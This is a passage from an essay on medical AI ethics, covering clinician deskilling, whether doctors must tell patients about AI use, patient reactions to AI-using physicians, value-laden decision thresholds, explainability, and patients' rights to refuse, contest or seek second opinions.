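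The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational and something else may have caused it. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterward, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even when they used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, which is also lower than the rate before its introduction. Lost skill can't easily explain that result, since the AI was there to help, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill, though perhaps long enough to become less attentive when the AI is off.

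If skill does fade, a hospital may not notice while its tool works well. Suppose a reviewer has come to accept nearly every output, catching only 10% of errors but never overturning a correct output. With a tool that makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, she leaves 45 errors, fewer than the 58 left by her more independent colleague. But if the hospital begins to treat a different group of patients and the tool's errors rise to 200 in 1,000, she leaves 180 and her colleague leaves 144. The hospital can check for fading skill as the Polish researchers did, by having clinicians handle some cases without the tool and comparing their results over time.

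## Must patients be told that AI informed their care?

A patient might reasonably want to know that a model had a part in her care, since a clinician who reviews the model's output may miss its errors. According to the disclosure thesis, clinicians are ethically obliged to tell patients when they use a machine-learning system. Hatherley describes this as the standard view in medical ethics, and notes that some of its supporters think not telling patients may amount to deceit. He rejects the thesis, although he had defended it a year earlier.

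In his doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2023) asks the reader to imagine a patient who has been ill for more than a year and has tried several treatments without success. A respected specialist recommends a new treatment that will be long and painful. The patient agrees, but shortly before it starts she learns that the specialist chose it because a machine-learning system recommended it. When he wrote the thesis, Hatherley believed the specialist should have told her this before she agreed.

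The doctoral thesis distinguishes a reactive duty to tell the patient, which applies only if she asks, from a proactive one, which applies even if she doesn't. Few people dispute the reactive duty. Even Glenn Cohen, a legal scholar who doubts that US law generally requires doctors to volunteer the information, thinks a doctor who falsely denies using AI may invalidate the patient's consent. But *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* points out that a patient who dislikes AI may not ask about it, because it may never occur to her that AI is involved.

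The disagreement is therefore about whether clinicians have a duty to tell patients about AI without being asked. Hatherley (2024) argues that clinicians who say nothing do no wrong, but he leaves open whether telling patients would be wise or admirable. He considers four arguments for the duty, based on risk, rights, materiality and autonomy.

### The argument from risk

Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, names three risks that even the best medical AI carries: cyberattacks, systematic bias, and a mismatch between the AI's implicit assumptions and the patient's own situation. Doctors already decide which risks to mention by how serious and likely they are, and Kiener argues that this standard sometimes requires them to mention these three. The mismatch is probably the best reason for telling the patient, because she may be the only person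 who can spot it. For example, an AI recommendation of early discharge after surgery might be based on the assumption that someone at home can help, and a patient who lives alone could correct this if she were told.

Hatherley thinks supporters of disclosure exaggerate some of the risks, and he seems to be right about cyberattacks. People who feed manipulated data into medical systems are more likely to be seeking insurance money than trying to hurt patients, and simple programs detect most such data. Ransomware has already shut down operating theatres, yet nobody asks doctors to warn patients about it.

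Hatherley's second objection is that a hospital should fix an unreliable tool, restrict it or stop using it. He argues that asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the hospital, the developer and the regulator. This objection holds for tools that nobody should be using, but a tool can be good enough to use and still carry a risk worth mentioning. Surgeons have to make an operation as safe as they can and also tell the patient what risk remains. Hatherley may also be too confident about how much risk hospitals can remove. He lists heat maps as a safeguard, but they did little to protect clinicians from a biased model in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues.

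Finally, Hatherley sees a double standard in asking doctors to disclose a model's biases when they don't disclose their own. He adds that experts tend to distrust algorithms, so doctors may be more likely to act on their own prejudices than on a machine's. The experiments on oversight don't settle this, since doctors in them both rejected good advice and followed bad advice. But a hospital can measure how often a tool is wrong in each group of patients, whereas a doctor usually can't measure her own bias. If the hospital has found that the tool is wrong more often for some groups, not telling patients is harder to excuse.

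If the tool performs badly for the patient's group, the hospital should first ask whether to use it on her. Disclosure is more useful when the evidence is limited, for example because the hospital has tested the tool on only 30 patients like her. The tool may still be the best one available, but she might want another test before agreeing to surgery. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, ask clinicians and institutions to disclose what they know about performance in such groups and to avoid assurances they can't support.

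### The argument from rights

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients may refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI, because people have a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the fear that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis. Patients can use this right only if they are told that AI is involved. Hatherley accepted this argument in his doctoral thesis but now finds the right implausibly broad. Patients also have rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control costs partly by influencing treatment, but they have no general right to refuse it. A hospital that honoured the right fully might also have to run a second set of equipment without AI.

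The argument for disclosure can rely on a weaker right, that of a competent patient to decline a treatment or consult another doctor. Neither choice requires the hospital to buy anything. But the argument then depends on materiality, meaning whether the use of AI could reasonably affect her choice.

### The argument from materiality

Information is material if a reasonable patient would consider it significant for a decision. Some US courts ask instead what a reasonable physician would customarily disclose, but Cohen points out that this standard is unclear for a new technology, because no custom exists yet. In *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, Zhang (2026) favours the Australian Rogers standard, under which doctors have to volunteer what an average patient would need to know and also respond to the particular patient's concerns. If a patient mentions that a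 computer once misdiagnosed her, her doctor might have to tell her about a model that most patients wouldn't care about.

Jessica Findley and colleagues propose an empirical test: a fact is probably material if learning it would lead many patients to change their treatment decision. They expect the use of AI to meet this test because people often avoid algorithms even when these outperform human judgement, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion.

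Hatherley's first objection comes from Cohen, who observes that doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients without telling anyone. This analogy weakens as the doctor defers more to the model. If she treats its score as one consideration among several, the score resembles a journal article. If she follows the model by default or approves its output without reading it, she has let the model make the decision.

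US courts have sometimes held that patients are entitled to know who is treating them. In *Hurley v. Kirk*, which Hatherley's doctoral thesis discusses, the Supreme Court of Oklahoma required a physician to obtain the patient's consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant portions of an operation. Advising a doctor is different from performing surgery, and the law professor Sara Gerke says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that current informed consent doctrine doesn't necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases. Ethically, though, the more a doctor defers to the AI, the stronger the reason to tell the patient. That reason is strongest when the doctor approves outputs without reading them, but such a doctor is also the least likely to want to tell the patient.

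Hatherley also argues that patients' preferences can't determine what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might change their decisions on learning that their doctor was gay, but this would not oblige the doctor to tell them. So Findley's test is insufficient. To require disclosure, a fact should also bear on something the patient is entitled to weigh, such as her chances of benefit and harm or who is responsible for the decision. Unlike the doctor's sexuality, a tool's error rate bears on her chances.

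Hatherley adds that algorithm aversion is irrational, so a reasonable patient wouldn't have it. But avoiding an algorithm is irrational only for someone with good reason to think it performs better. A patient who hears only that her doctor used AI doesn't know whether the AI performs better, and it may not if developers tested it on few people like her.

His remaining objection is that there is no evidence that people's aversion to algorithms extends to the clinicians who use them.

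### How patients react to doctors who use AI

Such evidence existed long before Hatherley wrote. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, gave people descriptions of a doctor assessing, for instance, a possible ankle fracture, with or without a computer's help. The participants included students, medical students and 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room. In every experiment, they rated the doctor who used no computer aid highest for diagnostic ability.

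In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) tested whether people think less of any doctor who needs help or only of one who uses a computer. Participants rated a doctor who used a computer significantly lower than one who decided alone, but they did not do so for a doctor who consulted an expert colleague.

The most recent experiment is larger. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements were alike except for what they mentioned about AI, and participants rated the doctors from 1 to 5:

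| AI use mentioned | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to make an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Administrative | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Diagnostic | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Therapeutic | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Hatherley's statement was therefore mistaken when he made it, and the newer experiment makes it harder to defend. But these results don't prove Findley's claim, because no participant was deciding whether to accept a treatment. The effects are also fairly small. The largest is the drop in willingness to see a doctor who uses AI for treatment. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person who saw the advertisement without AI would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the AI treatment advertisement about 61% of the time. If AI made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

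Doctors who used AI only for administration were also trusted less, and the differences between the three uses were not statistically significant. Someone worried about a wrong diagnosis has little reason to mind software that handles appointments, so part of the reaction is probably to the mention of AI itself. This gives some support to Hatherley's view that the aversion is a bias.

People may also react differently to a doctor they know. In focus groups on heart care reported in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if she used AI, and many saw it as a sign that she was keeping up to date. Some said their trust came from years of personal contact, which people don't have with a stranger in an advertisement.

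Trust also seems to depend on how the doctor uses the tool. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reports a survey of 524 US adults about diagnosis in complex cases. About 63% had the most trust in a physician who relied only on her own expertise, 27% in one who made a diagnosis and then consulted AI, and 8% in an arrangement where AI went first and a physician checked it. Nearly 94% said training in AI's limitations and errors was at least very important for their trust.

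Most people say they want to be told. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) summarises a *JAMA* article by Michelle Mello and colleagues that cites surveys on the subject. In these, 63% of US adults said it was "very true" that they would want notice of AI in their care, 60% would be uncomfortable with a physician relying on it, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly. Researchers quoted in Healio's *Most patients want to be notified about use of AI during their care* (2024) conclude that patients should be notified and that the question is "when and how".

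The widespread wish to be told about AI does not by itself show that clinicians owe patients this information, since patients may want to know many things that doctors needn't volunteer. But it does give a democracy reason to consider requiring notice, even if a doctor who says nothing does no wrong.

The surveys and experiments suggest that patients want to know when AI informed their care, but that some will trust the doctor slightly less if told, which gives doctors and hospitals an incentive to keep quiet. Reis and colleagues recommend that doctors explain why they use AI and how it may help the patient. This is sensible if patients are reacting merely to the mention of AI. But if a patient loses trust because she has learned that nobody tested the tool on people like her, she has a good reason, and a reassuring explanation would mislead her.

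### The argument from autonomy

Some tools have built-in value judgements. Hatherley gives the example of Watson for Oncology, which favoured treatments likely to lengthen a patient's life over those most likely to preserve quality of life. DreaMed Advisor Pro recommends insulin doses that aim to control blood sugar, although some patients would accept looser control to reduce the risk of their blood sugar falling too low. A patient who doesn't know this may agree to a treatment that fits those priorities better than her own.

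A decision threshold can hide such a disagreement. The 10% threshold for the test at the two hypothetical heart clinics is right only if the test does nine times as much good to a sick patient as harm to a healthy one. For a patient who minds the harm twice as much, the threshold should be 2 / (9 + 2), or about 18%. If her risk is 15%, the tool recommends the test even though she should decline it by her own values, and the doctor's screen may not show this conflict.

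Defenders of the argument also cite Bjerring and Busch's concern that doctors can't explain an opaque tool's output to their patients. Hatherley doubts that this happens often, and says that disclosure wouldn't help if it did, because the doctor could cite the AI's output but still couldn't explain it.

He thinks hidden values are no threat as long as the tool only assists a doctor who knows what they are and discusses the options with her patient. Textbooks contain values too, and doctors' own thresholds vary. But a doctor who sees only a recommendation may not know the tool's values, and tools don't always stay in an assisting role, as the simulation with trainee radiologists showed.

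Hatherley is right that merely telling patients that the doctor used AI would do little for their autonomy. The patient with the 15% risk needs to hear that the recommendation treats a missed disease as nine times as bad as a needless test. She would need to hear this even if the figure came from a textbook. The autonomy argument therefore supports a duty to disclose the value judgements behind a recommendation, whether they come from AI or another source.

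### When disclosure protects the hospital

Hatherley also warns that a duty to disclose could harm patients. Hospitals and developers might use disclosure to deflect blame for tools they should have tested better or never installed. A clinician who disclosed every use of AI might seem to have done all that the patient could expect of her.

A little evidence supports this concern. ECRI's *Why Are Patients More Concerned When Physicians Use Decision Support Tools?* (2013), a summary of research by Shaffer and colleagues, reports that patients were less likely to blame a physician for a bad outcome if she had used an electronic decision aid. In those scenarios, just mentioning the computer shifted some of the blame to it. Zhang expects physicians to protect themselves by disclosing too much, which would make patients anxious and turn the duty to disclose into a formality.

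Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, explain why disclosure shouldn't protect a hospital in this way. Consent can make some otherwise wrongful acts permissible, such as cutting into someone's body, but it can't make a deficient health service acceptable. Patients can't judge whether a tool is accurate or fix it if it isn't. They often sign long forms unread because they would otherwise go without care at that clinic. Cohen thinks the legal duty to disclose may be strongest when a doctor lacks good reason to believe the AI's recommendation. Spector-Bagdady and London reply that, ethically, the doctor shouldn't be seeking consent to such a tool in the first place.

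This is a good argument against treating disclosure as a substitute for testing, but patients may still have a claim to be told, because a hospital can owe them both testing and disclosure. Surgeons should explain operations even though a signed consent form doesn't excuse operating drunk. Keeping patients uninformed can also shield an institution. According to *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, patients rarely hear that AI contributed to a finding, and those who know are better able to ask questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that might otherwise go unnoticed.

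The same limits apply to exploitation, though these authors don't discuss it. Suppose Southside, the heart clinic that lowered its threshold to earn more commission, puts up a sign saying "We use AI to guide your care". The sign is true but changes nothing, because patients still don't know about the threshold or the commission.

Suppose Southside explains everything. Of the 300 patients with a 5% risk, 200 decline the test and 100 accept, perhaps because there is no other heart clinic nearby and they don't want to annoy its only doctor. The clinic's extra income falls from $60,000 to $20,000, and the net harm to these patients falls from 150 units to 50. Disclosure has done a lot of good, but the clinic still treats the last 100 patients unfairly, even though they know about the arrangement. It gives them this advice only because it is paid to, and it profits from their having nowhere else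 to go.

The case for telling patients about financial interests in an AI tool is stronger than the case for telling them that the tool was used. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, California's Supreme Court held that a physician seeking consent must disclose personal interests, including economic ones, that are unrelated to the patient's health but may affect the physician's medical judgement. In his doctoral thesis, Hatherley took this as strong support for disclosure when clinicians have a financial stake in the developer of a tool they use. Cohen suggests that the ruling might also apply to a hospital that adopts AI to cut costs. Neither argument for disclosure depends on whether patients dislike algorithms.

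### Matching the disclosure to the case

Telling every patient about every tool would be impractical. Susannah Rose, a biomedical informatics researcher at Vanderbilt University, argues through the Digital Medicine Society that dozens of algorithms may affect one patient in intensive care, so getting consent for each would be an impossible burden. She also told the medical writer Stacey Kusterbeck that long consent procedures can interfere with good care.

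Ohio University's *Heritage College of Osteopathic Medicine researcher tackles ethics of AI in health care* (2024) describes the alternative that Rose developed with her colleague Shapiro. They sort AI tools into three levels using a scoring system, and five criteria determine when and how patients should be notified:

- how much independence the AI has in making decisions
- how far it departs from established medical practice
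- whether it interacts directly with patients
- how much risk it adds
- how hard it would be to notify patients or obtain their consent

The first criterion reflects patients' assumption that a clinician is making the decisions, which becomes less true as a model decides more. By this criterion, even a tool sold as decision support has a lot of independence if everyone on the ward follows it by default.

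Mello and colleagues likewise caution, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, that disclosing every tool could overwhelm patients and erode their trust. Their framework ties disclosure to a tool's risk and to whether patients can act on the information. Applied to some hypothetical tools, those two considerations might give the following results:

| | The patient can act on the information | The patient can do little with it |
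|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | A model recommends surgery: explain its role and obtain consent | A sepsis alert in an emergency: treat first and explain afterwards |
| Lower risk | A chatbot collects symptoms before a visit: give notice and offer a phone number | Software sharpens X-ray images: publish a general notice |

Spector-Bagdady and London draw a similar line between a mental health chatbot, which people can choose not to use, and a sepsis alert, which neither the patient nor the clinician can usually switch off. They would have hospitals ask for consent only to the first kind, and only after establishing that the tool is safe, effective and fair. Zhang proposes four levels based on how much decision-making power the AI has. The physician's duty to inform and the allocation of liability depend on the level.

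The IHI Lucian Leape Institute's *Patient Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) holds that patients have a right to know when clinicians use generative AI in their care, but adds that disclosure may become less necessary as such tools become routine. That makes sense if disclosure is meant to correct a false expectation, because patients will eventually expect AI. It makes less sense if disclosure is meant to inform patients of a tool's weaknesses or a clinic's financial interests, which they won't learn about just because the technology is familiar.

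Proposals like these are more workable than a duty to disclose everything, but they tie disclosure to the patient's ability to act. A patient with only one clinic within reach can do little with the information, so the clinic would owe her less disclosure, even though she is the patient it can most easily exploit. If she can't act, the clinic should still publish the tool's results and any payments connected with the tool, so that regulators, journalists and patient groups can act for her. The clinic should always tell her about a payment that rises when she accepts a treatment, even if the tool's risk score is low.

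### What to tell the patient

Temsah and colleagues say that clinicians should explain whether a language model is involved, what it does, whether patient information leaves the institution, how far a human reviews the output and what remains uncertain. They add that a patient may know that a model was used without understanding whether it summarised her notes or largely determined her treatment. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* also includes the alternatives among the things to explain, and warns against dense technical language.

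When a prediction guides an important decision, four pieces of information would give the patient most of what she needs to know. She should hear what part the tool played in the recommendation, because that shows how far her doctor deferred to it. She needs evidence of how well the tool works for patients like her, since its overall accuracy may not apply to her. The doctor should say who reviewed the output and what that person did, because a doctor who "checks every result" may spend only ten seconds on each. And the patient should know who gains or saves money from her decision.

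At Northside, the hypothetical clinic with a fixed budget, a doctor might say this to a 45-year-old woman whose predicted risk is 20%:

> "I think you should consider an invasive test of your heart arteries. Part of my reason is that a computer program used your records to estimate a 20% chance that one of those arteries is dangerously narrow. We checked the program on 2,000 of our own patients and its estimates were close to what we found, but only 60 of them were women under 50, so I'm less sure of the figure for you. I examined you before I looked at the estimate, and I would have suggested the test anyway. Four out of five people with your estimate turn out not to have the disease, and the test can cause bleeding. The clinic earns nothing extra if you have the test, and saves money if you don't. Nobody here has a stake in the company that makes the program. You can say no or see another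 doctor first, and I'll look after you either way."

This takes about a minute to say, and every sentence has to be true. If the doctor read the estimate first, or wouldn't have suggested the test without it, she should say so. A doctor at Southside speaking to a patient with a 5% risk would have to mention the supplier's $200 and admit that the test does more harm than good on average at such a low risk, so she could hardly recommend it.

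## Can patients weigh the evidence behind a prediction, or refuse its use?

The 45-year-old woman at Northside now knows her predicted risk and how well the clinic has tested the program that estimated it. She has to decide whether to have an invasive test without knowing how the program works, and her doctor may not know either. Whether she can make that decision autonomously depends on how much autonomy requires her to understand.

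### What a patient has to understand

On a modest standard, a patient can decide autonomously if she knows enough to judge whom to trust: how often such predictions are right for people like her, what else she could do, and what she stands to gain or lose. A more demanding standard requires her to understand how the model reached its result. Hardly anyone could meet it, and many decisions in ordinary medicine would fail it too, since few patients could explain how a laboratory measures potassium or how an MRI scanner produces an image.

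By the modest standard, a patient can autonomously rely on an accurate model that nobody can explain, much as people already defer to doctors whose judgement they trust. Suppose she can follow either a tool that is right 90% of the time without explanation or a doctor who is right 80% of the time and gives good reasons. If she knows both figures and cares more about the right answer than the reasons for it, following the tool is sensible. Another patient may want reasons before agreeing to surgery, and she is equally entitled to that preference. But neither patient chooses autonomously if her doctor never mentions the alternative, or if the 90% figure comes from patients quite unlike her.

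The patient can't check the 90% figure herself, but she can ask who measured it, on which patients, and whether anyone who doesn't profit from the tool agrees. She doesn't need to know anything about computing to ask these questions, but they are only useful if the answers are truthful.

Patients also want to know what they can do about a prediction. A doctor can enter a lower cholesterol figure into the model and see how far a patient's predicted risk of heart disease falls, but that doesn't show what would happen if she lowered her cholesterol. The model was trained on data about which patients became ill, not about what happened when someone changed their habits or blood results, so her score could fall when she changes something that has no effect on her heart. Trials show that lowering cholesterol helps. Where no such trials exist, the doctor should be much more careful about advising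 a patient to change one of the model's inputs.

People seem to want such different amounts of explanation that no single standard would suit them all. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Perioperative Care* (Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2025) reports on five focus groups with 30 people aged 65 or older in and around the German city of Ulm. The more trusting participants thought explanations unnecessary, the more proactive ones thought them highly important, and the sceptics doubted that anyone could explain AI at all. Opinions were much the same in groups with more and less technical knowledge. The researchers recruited partly through mailing lists for older people interested in education, so the study can't show how common each attitude is, but it does suggest that doctors have to ask patients how much explanation they want.

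### The doctor who can't explain

The philosopher Berman Chan argues that a physician who can't explain a diagnosis or recommendation fails to give effective and respectful care, even when the recommendation is correct.

Chan starts from the American Medical Association's code of ethics, under which physicians owe patients effective care and respect for their dignity and autonomy. A patient who receives an upsetting diagnosis may refuse to believe it, and an explanation can remove a doubt that would have kept her from treatment. Being able to ask why and get an informative answer also gives her some dignity. A doctor who doesn't know why the software ranked one treatment first can't properly advise the patient about the others. The doctor may also struggle to keep the patient on chemotherapy once the side effects begin, because "the computer recommended it" offers little encouragement. To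 prescribe something for the side effects without undermining the treatment, the doctor may need to know roughly how the treatment works.

He allows two exceptions. A doctor may use an opaque system as a "co-pilot" if she can confirm its suggestion independently, as a writer can recognize a misspelling once a spellchecker marks it. She may also use one for a patient whose situation is dire, who gives informed consent and has little to lose.

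Alex London's objection also applies here: doctors already prescribe drugs such as lithium without knowing why they work. Chan replies, much as Bjerring and Busch did, that the doctor can at least look up the drug's trials. He adds a harder case, in which a model might combine pieces of data from many trials and recommend a drug for an illness that none of them studied. A doctor who looked up those trials would find nothing about her patient's condition. This is a good reason for caution, but an explanation of the model wouldn't replace the missing trial.

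Much of what Chan wants doctors to explain is about the disease and the drug, which they can explain no matter who or what suggested the treatment. His argument is stronger for a prediction that nobody can confirm, such as Mary's 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. Unless Mary is already in a desperate situation, Chan's rule seems to bar her doctor from using it. But Mary might very much want to know about it, and withholding an accurate warning because nobody can explain it would hardly respect her. Researchers Chan quotes say that patients have more faith in a physician who admits to not knowing an answer and promises to look into it than in one who dismisses the question. If they are right, Mary's doctor can treat her with respect by admitting to not knowing why the figure is so high.

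Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Chan's. They think AI may soon diagnose some conditions significantly better than physicians. If so, they argue, patients should have a right to be offered an AI diagnosis even if no physician can reconstruct the AI's reasoning.

Anne Gerdes (2025) warns that putting accuracy ahead of explanation could lead to a "double paternalism", in which the physician follows the tool and the patient follows the physician. That danger is greatest when the tool recommends what to do, rather than only giving a probability, because a recommendation already contains someone's judgement about which risks are worth taking.

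### The values inside a recommendation

In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argues that systems such as Watson for Oncology threaten shared decision-making if their value judgements are fixed and hidden. She fears that medicine, after decades of moving away from the idea that the doctor knows best, could start to assume that the computer does. She wants developers to build "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's goals, which she thinks could even help doctors and patients decide together.

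A patient's values enter through the decision threshold. As before, B is the benefit of treating someone who has the condition and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. The threshold is the risk p at which p × B equals (1 − p) × H, which is H / (H + B). The model can estimate a patient's risk, but B and H can't be determined from her blood tests because they depend partly on what she cares about.

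A well-calibrated model gives two patients the same 15% risk of having a condition. One is a retired teacher, for whom treatment would bring 9 units of benefit (B) if she has the condition and 1 unit of harm (H) if she doesn't. The other is a violinist. The drug slightly numbs everyone's fingertips, which the teacher would barely mind but which would harm the violinist by 1.5 units more, whether or not she is ill. Her B is therefore 7.5 instead of 9, and her H is 2.5 instead of 1.

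| | Teacher | Violinist |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if she doesn't have the condition (H) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Benefit if she has it (B) | 9 | 7.5 |
| Ratio of harm to benefit | 1:9 | 1:3 |
| Threshold, H / (H + B) | 10% | 25% |
| Average net benefit at 15% risk | +0.5 | −1.0 |

The teacher should take the drug and the violinist shouldn't, even though they have the same risk and both could accept the prediction. If the hospital has built the teacher's 10% threshold into the software, the software will recommend the drug to both.

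Only the ratio affects the threshold, so a patient doesn't have to put a number on her health. A doctor can ask, "If ten people like you took this drug and only one of them turned out to be ill, would it have been worth it?" The teacher's threshold is one in ten, and the violinist's is one in four. At a 15% risk, about one in seven is ill, which is enough for the teacher to take the drug but not the violinist. Their answers matter only between 10% and 25%, because below that range neither woman should take the drug and above it both should. A doctor with little time could save this conversation for patients whose risk falls where reasonable people would choose differently.

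The patients can weigh the evidence here as well as the stakes. If the clinic has found that people the teacher's age have a true risk of about 8% when the model predicts 15%, she should decline the drug too. She can understand why without knowing how the model works.

*Should we be afraid of medical AI?* objects that McDougall confuses AI in general with machine learning, overlooks how much large datasets could do to personalise medicine, and fails to distinguish giving evidence-based advice from making a decision. Personalisation doesn't justify a fixed threshold, since more data could make the estimate of the violinist's risk more precise without revealing how much she would mind losing feeling in her fingers. The distinction between advice and decisions is more important. If the doctor treats the recommendation as advice and asks the violinist about her work, the hidden threshold does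 her no harm. But the simulation with trainee radiologists suggests that advice can easily end up determining the decision.

### Refusing, contesting and asking for a second opinion

A patient who distrusts a prediction might challenge it, ask for another, or refuse to let anyone use it. Ploug and Holm have defended patients' rights to do all three.

The original argument for the right to refuse relied partly on patients' rational concerns about what AI will do to society. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts the right but rejects this argument for it, because someone would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. The objection is fair, since a hospital would be in an awkward position if it had to accept a refusal based on fear of monopolies but reject one based on religious belief.

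Ploug and Holm say that to contest a diagnosis, a patient needs to know what data the system uses, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between it and the staff. The doctor at Northside told her patient some of these things, and also who profits.

Ploug and Holm now think a right to a second opinion would protect patients better than consent or refusal. A patient who refuses AI has to give up its benefits to avoid its mistakes, and refusing doesn't correct those mistakes. As the tools improve, she will also be more tempted to accept them without thinking. A second opinion would let her keep the benefits and check the result.

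Patients can also ask for second opinions on doctors' diagnoses, so Ploug and Holm have to explain why patients need a special right to one when AI is involved. One reason is automation bias, which may leave the doctor unable to give an independent view. Another is that a doctor can reconsider when a patient challenges her, while a "locked" model will return the same wrong answer to the same data. The second opinion therefore has to come from another source, and Ploug and Holm would accept a second AI system, which might cost less than a physician's time, as long as its model was substantially independent of the first.

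Some arithmetic shows what the patient would gain. Suppose two independent sources each give the right answer to a yes-or-no question in 95% of cases:

| | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25% |
| Only the first right | 4.75% |
| Only the second right | 4.75% |
| Both wrong | 0.25% |

If the two models agree, the chance that the diagnosis is wrong falls from 5% to about 0.3%. If they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the patient learns that her case is doubtful but needs another test or a third opinion to resolve it. This holds only if the models' errors are independent. If both developers trained their models on the same hospital's records, agreement may mean little. Parchmann's participants saw the same problem with human doctors, since a second physician gives no true second opinion if both physicians rely on the same system.

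Ploug and Holm concede that a right to protect oneself from harm doesn't directly oblige anyone to set up a service for second opinions. But they argue that informed consent doesn't follow directly from a right to autonomy either, and it is still an acceptable way to protect that right. They also acknowledge that providing second opinions would cost money and add to clinicians' work. They want the health system to bear most of the duty to provide them, and whoever pays would need criteria for when to offer one, such as how important the decision is and how likely the tool is to be wrong.

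Ploug and other colleagues have since called for a wider set of patient rights. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, these are the rights to request an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, to seek a second opinion, and to refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data without consent. Ploug argues that patients differ in how much they care about accuracy, bias and the role of AI in their care, so regulators can't protect them merely by making each system safe. For example, an accurate and perfectly safe tool could still give the violinist the wrong advice. Søren Holm's 2024 lecture slides add a right to "human only" care.

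### What a refusal can demand

Human-only care may be hard to provide, and its cost depends on how much of the older service the hospital has kept. Suppose 200 of 10,000 women in an AI-supported breast screening programme refuse the AI. If the programme still employs enough radiologists, two of them can read those women's images at little extra cost. But if it has spent ten years training fewer radiologists, it may have to keep staff and a separate system just for the 200.

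*Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* observes that patients in Britain's National Health Service can refuse a treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, but may not be able to stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their tissue samples. Doctors usually decide how to process samples, partly because they oversee how the service spends its money.

In an October 2026 analysis of patients who refuse care assisted by language models, Temsah and colleagues distinguish negative claims from positive ones. A patient makes a negative claim when she asks the hospital to refrain from something, such as sending her records to a company. She makes a positive claim on the hospital's staff and money when she asks for a specialist to do by hand what the software does for everyone else. Temsah and colleagues consider the negative claim much stronger, particularly when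 it protects her privacy or prevents a machine from making an important decision about her. They don't think a refusal obliges a hospital to keep a complete second pathway without AI.

Temsah and colleagues think refusing a language model is less like refusing a drug than like a patient's interest in knowing whether a trainee will take part in her operation. This comparison seems right for a tool that contributes to the doctor's reasoning. It also suggests a limit, since a patient may object to the trainee without being entitled to choose every person the surgeon consults. The comparison works less well for software that searches records, drafts notes and scores risks all at once, because nobody can exclude it from a patient's care as they could exclude a trainee from an operation.

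They advise clinicians to find out what worries the patient, identify which uses of AI they can safely avoid, explain the alternatives and their drawbacks, and record what everyone agreed. This will often narrow the patient's objection. For example, a patient who fears that a company will keep her data may not object to a program that runs entirely inside the hospital.

Temsah and colleagues also say that refusal should not lead to disadvantage, but acknowledge that it may mean a slower review or a less thorough synthesis of the patient's records. A hospital can promise not to punish a patient for refusing, such as by moving her down the waiting list or dismissing her as difficult, but it can't guarantee that her care will be as good without the tool. Care without AI may also get worse over time if clinicians lose skill as they rely on it. Nobody yet knows how many patients would refuse or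 whether those patients would fare worse, and Temsah and colleagues list both as questions for research.

### The patient as a source of evidence

Patients often have information that a model lacks, so they can challenge its prediction as well as accept or refuse it. A challenge only works if the doctor believes them. In the focus groups described in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, participants wanted to be able to dispute an AI's recommendation and correct it when it was wrong.

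In July 2020 a hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn while she was still unwell. Someone there told her that she probably didn't realise how high some of the risk scores in her records were. The scores came from NarxCare, software that estimates patients' risk of misusing opioids. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, reports that pharmacies also turned her away and that nothing she knew about her own health could change the outcome.

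Pozzi calls this testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for when a listener gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about her social identity. Patients in pain are especially exposed to it because often no scan or blood test can confirm what they say. Doctors then look for signs that a patient is trustworthy, and Pozzi argues that they treat the risk score as such a sign without justification. The score applies a pattern found in a population to one person, and some of the data behind it, such as criminal history, may count against racial minorities because the police watch them more closely. The company won't reveal which data count or how much, so neither doctor nor patient can say what is wrong with a particular score.

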